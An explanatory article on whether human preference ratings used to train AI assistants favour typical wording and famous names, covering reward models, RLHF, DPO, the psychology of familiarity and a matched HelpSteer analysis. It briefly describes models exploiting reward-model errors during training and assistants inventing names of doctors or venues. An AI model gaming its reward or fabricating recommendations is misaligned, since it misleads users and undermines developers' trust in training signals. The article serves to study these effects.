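# Familiarity and Prominence Bias in the Human Preference Judgments Used to Train AI Models

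## How human choices become training data, and what would count as bias

To build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, companies start with a base model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Later, people called raters compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The records of their choices are called preference data. In preference training, developers use this data to adjust the model until it gives more answers like the ones raters picked.

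Developers want raters to reward accuracy, usefulness and a sensible tone. But a rater may also like an answer because it uses common phrases, or because it names a restaurant, a newspaper or an opinion that the rater has met many times before. If many raters do this, the preference data will favour the familiar and the famous, and training can pass that preference on to the finished model. The evidence that this happens is uneven. Researchers have tested the effect of typical wording directly in preference data, but they have tested the effect of famous names much less.

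### One comparison, from prompt to choice

Suppose a user asks an assistant where to have dinner in a city. Answer A recommends a restaurant that every guidebook lists, and Answer B recommends one that few people outside its neighbourhood have heard of. The restaurants are equally good, cost the same and suit the request equally well, and the answers are equally clear.

The two answers a rater chooses between can come from the same model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and then draws one at random according to those probabilities, so running the same prompt again can produce a different answer. Developers usually first train the base model on examples of good answers so that it replies to requests, then sample answers from the trained model.

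*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known public account of this work, describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so this small group produced a large number of comparisons, on some 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not "human values" in general. Companies have since become less open. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process and notes that, as of 2026, no open model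 comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

The design of the rating form matters for a pair like the two restaurants. Some forms use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. An early form from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had eight points and no tie, so a rater who found two answers equally good still had to favour one, and a recognised name could tip the choice. Developers then commonly reduce the rating to "chosen" and "rejected". As Lambert points out, "chosen" means only that an answer beat the alternatives on the screen, so both may have been right or both wrong.

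### From choices to a score

Raters cannot read every answer that a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To connect such numbers with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

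P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the logistic function of the reward difference. With equal rewards, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.0, the difference of 0.4 gives A a 60% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1.4 raises that to 80%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because the differences stay the same. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and not a law of nature.

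Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose 100 raters compare the two restaurant answers and 60 choose the famous restaurant. A reward model that scores the answers equally, as their quality warrants, has an average loss of 0.693. One that scores the famous restaurant 0.405 higher predicts the 60–40 split and has an average loss of 0.673, so training favours it. The loss is the same whether raters chose the restaurant for its food or because they knew its name.

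A lean toward famous names can also spread beyond the pairs that raters saw. A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs the score. It was already trained on text about many restaurants, so if famous names won often enough in the training pairs, it may score famous names higher in general. To test how well reward models generalize across people, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the contractors. This is reassuring for quality but less so for bias, because hiring more people from the same pool will not average out a lean that the whole pool shares.

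### From the score to the finished model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Too much of this training produces text that exploits the reward model's errors. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which preference training started. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, each answer's probability under the tuned model is divided by its probability under the reference model, and the logarithm of that ratio is averaged over the answers the tuned model produces. If the reference model gave the famous restaurant a 10% chance and the tuned model gives it 40%, the ratio is four and its logarithm is about 1.39. A setting called β multiplies that number, so the answer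 loses 0.14 from its score at β = 0.1 and 1.39 at β = 1. When β is small, the reward mostly determines which answers become more probable, and any lean in the reward affects them too. The balance between reward and penalty has an exact solution, which can be used to calculate how far a given lean will grow.

Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the 2026 models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were trained without a KL penalty to a reference model. This change applies mostly to training on tasks such as coding and tool use, where a program can check the result. No program can check which of two good restaurants is better, so for such requests developers still depend on somebody's preference.

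Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the reward can be rewritten in terms of the tuned model's own probabilities, relative to the reference model, and put directly into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then raises the probability of chosen answers against rejected ones, with the largest corrections on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. DPO is simpler, but it does not protect against bias among raters. According to Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, it captures equivalent preference relationships from the data without the intermediary reward model.

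Developers often replace the human rater with another language model, called an AI judge, which is cheaper and faster. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. AI judges have their own biases. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a "familiar knowledge bias", in which judges favour an answer that states a commonly known fact or idiom over one that follows the instruction. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that lists of judge biases now include a "familiarity bias" towards text that the judge can easily predict. Findings about one kind of rater, human or AI, therefore may not hold for models whose preference data came largely from the other.

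### What a rater might favour

"Familiar" can describe several features of an answer, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. Answer A may use typical wording, including stock phrases such as "a must-visit in the heart of the old town". Researchers measure how typical the wording is by the average log-probability per token that a language model gives the text. Answer A also names a well-known entity, the famous restaurant. It may cite a mainstream source, such as a national newspaper, where B cites a neighbourhood blog. And it may repeat the popular opinion that the old town has the best cooking, where B states that the good cooks have moved to the suburbs.

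An experimenter can change any of these without changing the others. For example, rewriting B in guidebook prose does not make its restaurant famous. In data that nobody has manipulated, however, they tend to vary together. A famous name has usually appeared more often in a language model's training data than an obscure one, and the model tends to give it a higher probability. A typicality score for a whole answer therefore probably reflects, in part, the fame of the names in it as well as its phrasing.

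Familiarity also differs from prominence. Familiarity is how often a particular rater has met this restaurant, or something like it, while prominence is how much public attention the restaurant gets, which an outsider can measure in Wikipedia page views or numbers of reviews. A rater who lives next door to the obscure restaurant knows it well and may never have heard of the guidebook favourite. Preference data rarely include the information needed to separate the two. The form that Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors had a dozen items, on overall quality, invented facts, harmful advice and the like, but none on whether the contractor knew the things that an answer named.

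Pooling many raters' judgments dilutes one rater's fondness for a nearby place that the others have never heard of. Things that many raters know are, more or less by definition, prominent. So even if each rater leans only towards what he or she personally knows, a reward model trained on all their judgments will tend to lean towards what is famous, at least among the sort of people who do this work.

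### A preference that remains when quality is equal

From here on, a preference for the famous restaurant counts as a bias if it remains when quality is equal. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea for typical wording in an equation where the reward is the answer's true usefulness plus a weight α times its typicality. Bias means that α is above zero with usefulness held fixed. A restaurant's fame or a newspaper's standing can replace typicality in the equation.

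Other definitions of bias classify the same behaviour differently. Researchers have argued for years over "popularity bias" in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) adopts a definition under which a focus on popular items is bias only if it lowers the system's value or harms someone. A rival definition counts recommending popular items at higher rates as bias in itself. *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* (2021) traces popularity to two causes: the quality of the item, which it calls benign, and conformity, in which people follow the group against their own taste, which it calls harmful. The equal-quality test is closest to this last view. Under that test, preferring a famous restaurant because its food is better is not bias.

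However, famous restaurants often are better, or at least a rater has reason to think so. Established newspapers often have editors and fact-checkers that a blog lacks. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that extra attention for best sellers may not be a problem if they are of higher quality or appeal to more people. A rater who has eaten at neither restaurant is like the people described in *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023), who care only about quality but cannot observe it, so they use popularity as a noisy indication of it.

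How well popularity indicates quality depends on the setting. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated a cultural market in which exploring the options takes effort. Choosing what was popular brought good items to the top when the effort required was intermediate, but was more likely to hinder them when it was lower or higher.

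Fame and quality seem only loosely linked among restaurants. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) found that the restaurants AI models recommend in large American cities have three to five times as many reviews as a typical establishment, but ratings at most a tenth of a star higher. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) compared the answers of four AI assistants with a census of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in Bali. Venues with more reviews were more likely to be recommended. Star ratings made no clear difference to whether a venue was recommended, but they did help predict which of the recommended venues came first. Norly, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, funded and conducted the Bali study. Both studies examined finished models, and neither shows that raters caused the pattern; web search or the original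 training text could have caused it. They also do not prove that the models were wrong to favour places with many reviews, since an average of 4.6 stars over 2,000 reviews is stronger evidence of quality than the same average over twelve.

A further complication with preference data is that the model writing the answers sometimes makes things up. When models answered without web search, Ibrahim and Zaki could match only 4% of the doctors that one model recommended, and 11% of another's, to a clinician in the right city. They could match 48% of the hospitals that the second model recommended, and the web covers hospitals far more densely than doctors. A rater who distrusts an unfamiliar name in a model's answer is therefore often right. That distrust is less justified when the model can search the web. In that setting, Pitenin found about one invented venue per thousand mentions.

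Familiar claims are also easier to check. The rater knows from memory that the famous restaurant exists and roughly what it serves. Confirming the same about the lesser-known one may take ten minutes that the rater doesn't have. Raters told to mark down invented facts are being careful when they choose the answer they can vouch for, but over thousands of comparisons their choices push the data in the same direction as a simple preference for famous names would.

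What separates prominence as evidence from prominence as bias is what happens when better information arrives. Suppose a rater believes that eight in ten famous restaurants are good and only five in ten obscure ones. Picking the famous one blind is sensible. Now give the rater solid proof that both kitchens are equally good. Fame has nothing left to predict, and if the rater goes on choosing the famous restaurant more than half the time, the remainder is bias. (An exception is a user who wants the famous place for its own sake, say to show it to a visitor. For that request the two restaurants were never equally good.)

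If a researcher matches two restaurants on quality but does not tell the raters, sensible raters will still pick the famous one, and the result will mix reasonable inference with bias. A cleaner test shows raters the evidence of quality, changes only the name or the source, and randomizes which answer comes first. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) similarly argues that measuring how far a preference model's preferences diverge from people's requires isolating a feature experimentally. Preference training does not distinguish inference from bias, because both are recorded as one answer chosen and one rejected, and the reward model fits the same score gap to both. Picking the famous restaurant was reasonable for a rater who knew nothing else about the two, but the assistant may make the same guess in conversations where it has reviews of both.

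## Why people like and believe what they already know

People can come to like something because they have encountered it before, and to believe a statement because they have heard it before. A rater may therefore pick a famous restaurant without thinking about its fame. Psychologists studied both tendencies long before anyone trained an AI model on human choices, mostly using invented words, simple pictures and trivia. Few researchers have observed how paid raters read and compare long answers, so applying the older findings to preference data requires some care.

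### Liking after repeated exposure

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) showed 72 people invented seven-letter words on cards, for about two seconds each, and had them say each word aloud. Each person saw some words 25 times and others ten times, five times, twice, once or not at all. He then told them the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a seven-point scale, whether each meant something good or bad. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them more often. Pleasant-sounding words could not account for this result, because the words shown most often varied from person to person.

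Practice had also made the words easier to pronounce, and that alone might have made them more pleasant. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-looking characters that people only looked at, and ratings rose with exposure for eleven of the twelve. He also tested yearbook photographs of male students, which people rated by how much they might like the man. The effect was less regular and appeared for nine of the twelve photographs. These experiments are the classic demonstrations of the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly.

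Liking rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to ten adds about as much liking as going from 100 to 1,000. Ten more exposures to a word someone has already encountered 1,000 times add less than half a per cent of that amount. Zajonc used this to explain why two other researchers found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. By the same logic, seeing a well-known name a few more times during a day's work should hardly change a rater's opinion of it. The difference between a name the rater has known for years and one they have never seen could matter much more, if liking keeps rising over that many exposures.

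Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether exposure causes liking or liking causes exposure. Zajonc had 100 students choose the more favourable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, and in 82% of the pairs the preferred word was also the more common one in print. (Christian and colleagues report a related tendency in reward models, which overvalue frequent tokens.) Students also preferred countries, fruits and flowers whose names appeared more often. But Zajonc acknowledged that people may grow many roses because they like them. Similarly, a restaurant may be famous because people liked the food.

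Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, combined the experiments of the next twenty years in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, and found an overall correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. If half the items are familiar, half are new and ratings follow a normal distribution, the familiar items score about half a standard deviation higher, and a randomly chosen familiar item beats a randomly chosen new one about 65% of the time. People in these experiments had almost no other basis for their ratings. Two answers from an AI model usually differ in accuracy, length and tone as well, so familiarity probably decides fewer comparisons than that figure suggests. The size of the effect also varied with the type and complexity of the material, how long people saw it and how long they waited before rating it.

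Repeated exposure does not always increase liking. In *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults*, Chow, Rhodes and colleagues (2022) ran four online experiments, each with 92 to 96 paid participants recruited through Prolific. Participants saw 24 faces between one and seven times each, then rated those faces and 24 new ones. Repetition made no difference at any age. In each experiment, the data were at least 16 times more likely if repetition had no effect on liking than if it had one. The effect may have been absent because most participants noticed that faces were repeating, or because some were reluctant to call one stranger more likeable than another for no reason. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that familiarity will sway every online judgment.

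### Ease of processing

Familiar things are easier to take in. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easy it feels to perceive, read or recall something. According to Schwarz (2023), people find an object more beautiful when it is easy to perceive and a statement more believable when it is easy to process, even if the ease comes from something unrelated to the object or statement. Furrowing one's brow, for instance, makes many kinds of mental tasks feel harder.

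*Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) proposes that the more easily people process an object, the more they like it. If so, anything that makes an object easier to process should make people like it more, even if they see it only once. In one experiment the paper reviews, people looked at slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects. Just before each picture, a faint outline of the same object or a different one flashed too briefly to notice. When the outline matched, people recognised the object faster and liked the picture more. In another experiment, people liked a picture best after reading a matching word ("dog" before a dog), less after a related word ("key" before a lock) and least after an unrelated one. Facial electrodes also recorded more activity in the smiling muscle within three seconds of an easily processed picture, before people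 had rated it.

The findings on typical examples are the part of this research most relevant to AI answers. Reber and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred typical furniture, faces, dogs and watches to unusual ones. Typical examples are also easier to process. Stock phrases are typical in a similar sense, so a rater might prefer "a must-visit in the heart of the old town" partly because it is easy to read, though this extrapolates from objects and faces to prose. Expertise may also weaken the preference. In an experiment with music, novices preferred typical chord progressions, but experts did not.

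Different sources of mental ease, or fluency, may affect different judgments. Alter and Oppenheimer concluded in a 2009 review that fluency "exerts the same influence on judgments independently of how it is generated". Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*. They showed online participants trivia statements, varying whether each one reworded a claim from earlier in the session and how clearly it stood out from the background. Repeated content had more effect on whether people thought a statement true, while visual contrast had more effect on whether they found it attractive. If raters behave similarly, a familiar claim would mainly raise an answer's score for accuracy and a clean layout its score for presentation, but a single choice between two answers would combine these effects.

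### Competing explanations of mere exposure

Zajonc thought that people and animals are wary of anything new and relax once repeated encounters have done them no harm. In another experiment, he measured the electrical conductance of people's skin, which rises with arousal, and found that invented words produced smaller responses the more often people had seen them.

Psychologists who explain the effect by fluency disagree about how ease turns into liking. Reber and colleagues argue that ease feels pleasant and that people mistake this pleasure for a response to the object. Bornstein and D'Agostino proposed in 1994 that people sense the ease, look for a reason and conclude that they must like the object, especially when they don't realize they have seen it before. In an experiment that helps to separate these accounts, researchers warned some participants that background music might affect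 how easily things came to mind, and others that it might affect their feelings. Only the warning about feelings removed the preference for easily processed pictures. This suggests that people mistake a pleasant feeling for liking the picture, and stop doing so once they have another explanation for the feeling.

A newer account holds that repeated exposure increases liking by making an item more salient, meaning that it stands out more from its surroundings. In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) noticed that the same number of exposures had led to different ratings in different experiments. On a scale from −3 to 3, Chinese characters that people had seen nine times averaged 0.77 when other characters in the slideshow appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. Comparisons across experiments are weak evidence,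 so Mrkva and Van Boven varied the number of exposures and the relative frequency separately. People liked an item more when it appeared more often than the others, but the number of exposures itself had no significant effect. Their measurements also linked liking more closely to salience than to fluency or reduced wariness.

Relative familiarity could matter when raters compare two answers side by side. A well-known restaurant in Answer A would stand out against an unknown one in Answer B, but not against another well-known one. Mrkva and Van Boven also found that frequent exposure makes evaluations more extreme. They expected this to help things people already find neutral or pleasant, and to offset some of the gain from exposure for things people dislike. A rater who distrusts a famous newspaper may therefore not favour an answer that cites it.

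The psychologist Daniel Berlyne's two-factor theory also accounts for boredom. During the first few encounters, a person enjoys something more as they get used to it and begin to notice details. Tedium builds up at the same time and eventually outweighs this benefit, so liking plotted against the number of exposures forms an inverted U.

### When familiarity stops helping

A meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles on mere exposure found that liking typically rose with repetition, then levelled off and declined. This pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard. When liking peaks depends on the material and how closely people attend to it. In one set of four experiments, liking rose steadily in the two that used Zajonc's materials and procedures. It rose and then fell in a third, which was designed to make people pay more attention. In the fourth, which used simpler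 words, liking fell as exposure increased.

Interest in a new song can rise over repeated plays before it falls. *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023) examined how some 52,000 users of the music service Deezer listened to newly released songs. About 62% of first plays lasted through most of the song. Among people who played a song at least 17 times, the share of plays that lasted this long rose at first and later fell. Among those who played it between five and 16 times, the share fell from the start. Interest also fell from the start in earlier work on classic rock, which listeners probably already knew. People who play a song many times presumably liked it from the start, so the data show how interest develops but don't prove that repetition caused it.

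Full-time raters may be far along this curve for some kinds of text, because a person who reads hundreds of AI answers a week sees the same openings and stock phrases far more often than an occasional user does. Such raters may be tired of phrases that others still find pleasant. Developers cannot use laboratory curves for invented words to determine when raters reach that point.

People also discount ease when they notice where it comes from. In one experiment that Reber and colleagues describe, participants mistook clearly printed words for words they had seen earlier, but not when they knew that the experimenter had varied the clarity. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) report a similar difference in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, from an advertising study with pictures of fictitious products. Each additional exposure raised the attractiveness of a product's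 proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. A rater who thinks "I only like this because I know the place" might correct for that familiarity, but ordinary rating forms don't prompt raters to think about it.

People sometimes prefer what is hard to process. *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (Graf and Landwehr, 2017) cites research linking aesthetic preference to difficulty, as well as a larger body of research linking it to ease. A traveller who asks for somewhere few tourists go wants an unfamiliar name, and a sensible rater will take that into account.

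### Believing what one has heard before

In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate 60 plausible statements, some true and some false, in each of three sessions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared in all three sessions. Their average truth rating on a seven-point scale rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of statements that were new in each session did not rise. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found that repeated statements were rated about 0.39 standard deviations truer than on first reading, and about 0.49 truer than new statements.

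Knowing a fact only partly protects people from believing a false claim that contradicts it. In experiments that Fazio and colleagues published in 2015, people read false claims, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Claims seemed truer to people who had read them before, even those who later answered a question about the fact correctly. The review *Judging Truth* explains such results by how people judge claims. They tend to accept new claims because most claims they meet are true, they take ease of processing as a sign of truth, and they can check a claim against memory but do not always do so.

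The habit of checking claims can be strengthened. When young adults judged whether each claim was true on first reading it, they later relied on their knowledge and the illusion disappeared. In related experiments, older adults showed the illusion only for claims they knew little about. Telling raters to look for errors is still unlikely to remove the illusion, because they first met most familiar claims years ago, in a classroom or on television, without evaluating them. The effect also appears in experiments that ask people directly whether statements are true. Giving raters time and tools to check a claim might remove it.

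People partly learn to trust statements that are easy to process, and they can learn the opposite. Vogel and colleagues describe an experiment by Unkelbach in which participants saw true statements in faint type and false ones in clear type. The participants later judged repeated statements, which are also easier to process, less likely to be true. However, when a later study varied both contrast and repetition in the test, people reversed their judgment only for contrast and still trusted repeated statements more. A rater who has learned that polished AI prose often hides mistakes may distrust polish but still trust familiar claims.

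### When recognition is a good guide

Recognising a name can be useful even to someone who knows nothing else about it. In 2002 Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer described the recognition heuristic, in which people who recognise only one of two things infer that it ranks higher on whatever is in question. In their best-known example, students judged whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. San Diego, the correct answer, was chosen by 62% of students in Chicago and by all of the German students, many of whom had never heard of San Antonio. In an experiment with pairs of German cities, American students chose the city they recognised in about 90% of the cases where they recognised only one.

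The rule works when recognition correlates with the quality being judged. Large cities appear in the news more often, so more people have heard of them. Suppose the recognised city is larger in 80% of pairs where someone recognises only one, and other knowledge gives the right answer in 60% of pairs where they recognise both. Someone who recognises all of 100 cities can never use the rule and gets 60% of pairs right. Someone who recognises only 50 can use it in about half the pairs. If they guess when they recognise neither city, they get about 68% right overall. Goldstein and Gigerenzer called this a "less-is-more" effect.

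Whether recognition helps a rater therefore depends on the question. It is probably a good guide to which restaurant is larger or has more reviews, but it seems much less reliable for judging which has better food, going by the star ratings in Ibrahim and Zaki's study. Recognition can also help a rater catch names the model made up.

People do not follow the rule blindly. Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2003 that students often judged invented foreign-sounding cities to be larger than towns near their university that they recognised and knew to be small. Knowledge about a restaurant could likewise outweigh a famous name. But recognition can also be mistaken. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013) note that names seem more famous to people when they are easy to read, and Mrkva and Van Boven cite evidence that ease of processing affects how large people think a city is. An answer full of easily pronounced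 names might therefore be rated slightly higher even if the rater has never heard of any of them.

### From the laboratory to the rating screen

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how raters read. Through Prolific they paid 300 people three dollars each to complete a short tutorial and compare ten pairs of answers. The 1,000 pairs came from a public set of preference data that Anthropic had collected to make its assistant more helpful, and three people rated each pair. All text on the screen was blurred except where the rater pointed the mouse, so the researchers could record which words each rater uncovered and for how long.

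Raters often decided before they had read everything. They seldom skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected. On average they skipped about 22 words of the rejected answer and 16 of the chosen one. This may be efficient, since raters can spot a bad answer early, and those who agreed with each other had read about as much as those who disagreed. Still, the order of information could matter. If Answer B names an unknown restaurant in its first line and gives the evidence for its quality in its last, some raters will read the name but miss the evidence.

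In 54% of the comparisons, the rater re-read something, most often the answer they then chose. Among raters who re-read, 74% looked at the chosen answer last, which De Langis and colleagues suggest was a final check before submitting. People looking for confirmation would presumably notice reasons to keep their first impression more readily than reasons to change it, but the recordings cannot show what anyone was thinking. Raters tended to agree with each other more when they re-read and less when they moved back and forth between the answers.

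Raters spent roughly a third of a second per word on answers that averaged about 135 words, so a comparison took far longer than the glimpses of a circle or a face in the psychology experiments. With more time, people may stop preferring things just because they are easy to see. Reber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred high-contrast circles when they saw them for up to three seconds, but not when they saw them for ten. Small differences in typeface or contrast are therefore unlikely to sway a careful rater. Repeated claims could still do so, because the illusory truth effect can last for weeks and occurs when people read whole sentences.

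Much of the research on mere exposure uses material that is meaningless to participants, such as Japanese characters they cannot read. Curmei and colleagues note that this controls for what people have seen before but makes the results harder to apply to real content. An AI answer gives a rater plenty to judge besides familiarity. On the other hand, a pair of answers provides the contrast that these effects often seem to need. In experiments, related photographs made claims more believable when the same people also judged claims with unrelated photographs or none. When each person saw only one of these three conditions, photographs made no difference.

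The raters were told to choose the more helpful answer and were shown good and bad examples. After each choice they picked a reason from a list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. Someone drawn to a familiar name would probably tick "more helpful" in good faith. Helpfulness was also hard to judge. Agreement among the raters was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they matched the choice in the original data 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When a comparison is this close, a slight attraction to one answer can decide the choice.

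Many companies also hire specialists to rate, for example, medical or legal answers. Specialists know more obscure names and can check claims better, and the experiment with chord progressions suggests that experts may have a weaker preference for what is typical. But expertise may not be enough, since Fazio and colleagues found that people can fail to use what they know. Specialists have also heard the standard view of their field more often than anyone else.

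The study by de Langis and colleagues is an imperfect picture of how raters work. Reading through a small moving window is slower than normal reading, as several pilot participants complained, and the researchers left out the longest tenth of the examples. They also did not ask raters which names or facts they already knew, so the recordings cannot show whether anyone who stopped halfway through an answer had been persuaded by something familiar. Experiments that change only the name on a text come closer to testing that.

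## Do raters prefer predictable wording?

A language model can score any text for predictability, so researchers can study typical wording without asking raters what they already know. They take existing human ratings, score the answers, and check whether raters tended to prefer the more predictable one. Zhang and colleagues did this in *Verbalized Sampling* (October 2025, accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML for 2026), which contains the most direct test so far of whether raters favour typical text. The paper is better known for a prompting method that makes a model's answers more varied.

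### The HelpSteer test

For HelpSteer, a public dataset from Nvidia, people rated AI answers one at a time, with separate scores for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues paired answers to the same prompt and kept 6,874 pairs with equal correctness scores. They treated correctness as the true usefulness in their equation and helpfulness as the reward, so any remaining preference for the more typical answer would count as bias.

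Zhang and colleagues used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to measure typicality, the average log-probability per token. Each model scored each answer together with its prompt. The researchers then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula, using the difference between two answers' typicality scores to predict which answer got the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α, the weight that raters put on typicality, was 0.57 with Llama's scores and 0.65 with GLM's, each with a standard error of 0.07. If α were zero, chance would produce an estimate this far from zero less than once in a hundred trillion samples.

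The result from the second base model adds less confirmation than it seems to, because it relies on the same ratings and language models largely rank texts the same way by predictability. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, scored more than a million research abstracts with several models and found rank correlations of at least 0.93 between the models' scores.

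### What the coefficients mean

The size of α depends on the units of the typicality score, so the effect is easier to interpret as odds. In the 6,874 pairs, a lead of one standard deviation in typicality raised an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness score by a factor of 1.42 with Llama's scores and 1.47 with GLM's. An answer with that lead won about 59% of the time. The two factors imply that one standard deviation was about 0.6 on the log scale, which means the base model gave the tokens of the more typical answer about 1.8 times the probability, on average, that it gave the tokens of the other.

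Zhang and colleagues also report a gain of 17 to 19 percentage points in win probability. This is the gap between an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival, which won about 41% of the time, and an answer one standard deviation more typical, which won about 59%. The more typical answer's advantage over an even contest is therefore about nine points. Many pairs differ by less than one standard deviation, and if the differences follow a normal distribution, the more typical answer won about 57% of all the matched pairs. The Decoder, a news site, greatly overstated the result when it reported that raters "almost always" picked the answers that the base models ranked as most likely.

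In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues used 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness scores, and added the difference in correctness to the formula. The estimates of α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49, but the odds per standard deviation rose to 1.80 and 1.83, a win rate of 64 or 65%. The odds rose because the answers in this wider set differed about twice as much in typicality. Answers that differ in correctness apparently tend to differ in predictability too, perhaps because some of the wrong answers were also garbled.

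### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. Using five smaller base models, they counted how often the chosen answer had the higher likelihood. They report rates 4 to 12 points above the 50% expected by chance, although the lowest rates they plot are closer to 2 points above it.

| Dataset | Who made the choices | How often the chosen answer was more typical (range over five base models) |
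|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | People and AI | 58.8–61.7% |

With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two points, so chance could explain the lowest rate. The effect was weakest in the TL;DR data, where people made all the choices. UltraFeedback records an AI judge's preferences and Skywork mixes its sources, so both provide little evidence about human raters. Most of that evidence comes from the two HelpSteer datasets, with weaker support from TL;DR.

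Human choices are noisy, which makes a rate of 58% more substantial than it may look. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer only 68% of the time. If every choice had the same amount of noise, that figure would mean that people picked their usual favourite about 80% of the time, so even a perfect prediction of each rater's usual taste would be right only that often. Those comparisons concerned how an assistant should use its memory of a user, so noise may differ elsewhere.

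A bigger weakness is that the counts for the four datasets don't control for other differences between the answers. Most of these datasets have no separate correctness scores, so Zhang and colleagues could not repeat the matched test. If good answers are usually more predictable than bad ones, an unbiased rater would also choose the more predictable answer more than half the time. The similar rates for people and GPT-4 fit this explanation as well as they fit a shared bias.

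### Equal correctness is not equal quality

The matched HelpSteer test is stronger, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. One answer gives the quantities and puts the steps in order. The other also contains no errors, but it rambles and never mentions rinsing the kettle afterwards. A rater would be right to score the first as more helpful. If clear and complete answers also tend to be more predictable, the regression will attribute their higher scores to typicality.

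HelpSteer also has scores for coherence, complexity and verbosity, so researchers could test part of this objection by holding those scores fixed as well. The correctness scores are whole numbers from 0 to 4, so two answers that both scored 3 may contain mistakes of different seriousness.

Length is a likely confounder. The first few tokens of a text are hard to predict, and a short text has few easier tokens to offset them. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports a one-word story, "Silence", that looked about three times as surprising per token as an average story when scored without its prompt. Giving the model the prompt first reduces the problem, and Zhang and colleagues' scores do take the prompt into account. A longer answer may still score as more typical, and raters often like longer answers. Zhang and colleagues did not include length in their regression. For the four further datasets,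 they do not specify whether they averaged the likelihood over tokens or added it up. Adding it up would usually make the shorter answer score as more typical, so the direction of any error there is unclear.

Typicality scores also depend on a text's content, not only its wording. Zhang and Evans gradually replaced words in research abstracts with synonyms and recomputed each abstract's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The scores settled within half a standard deviation of the original abstract's score, which suggests that they mostly reflected content and only partly wording. If the same is true of AI answers, the HelpSteer raters may have preferred expected advice as much as stock phrases.

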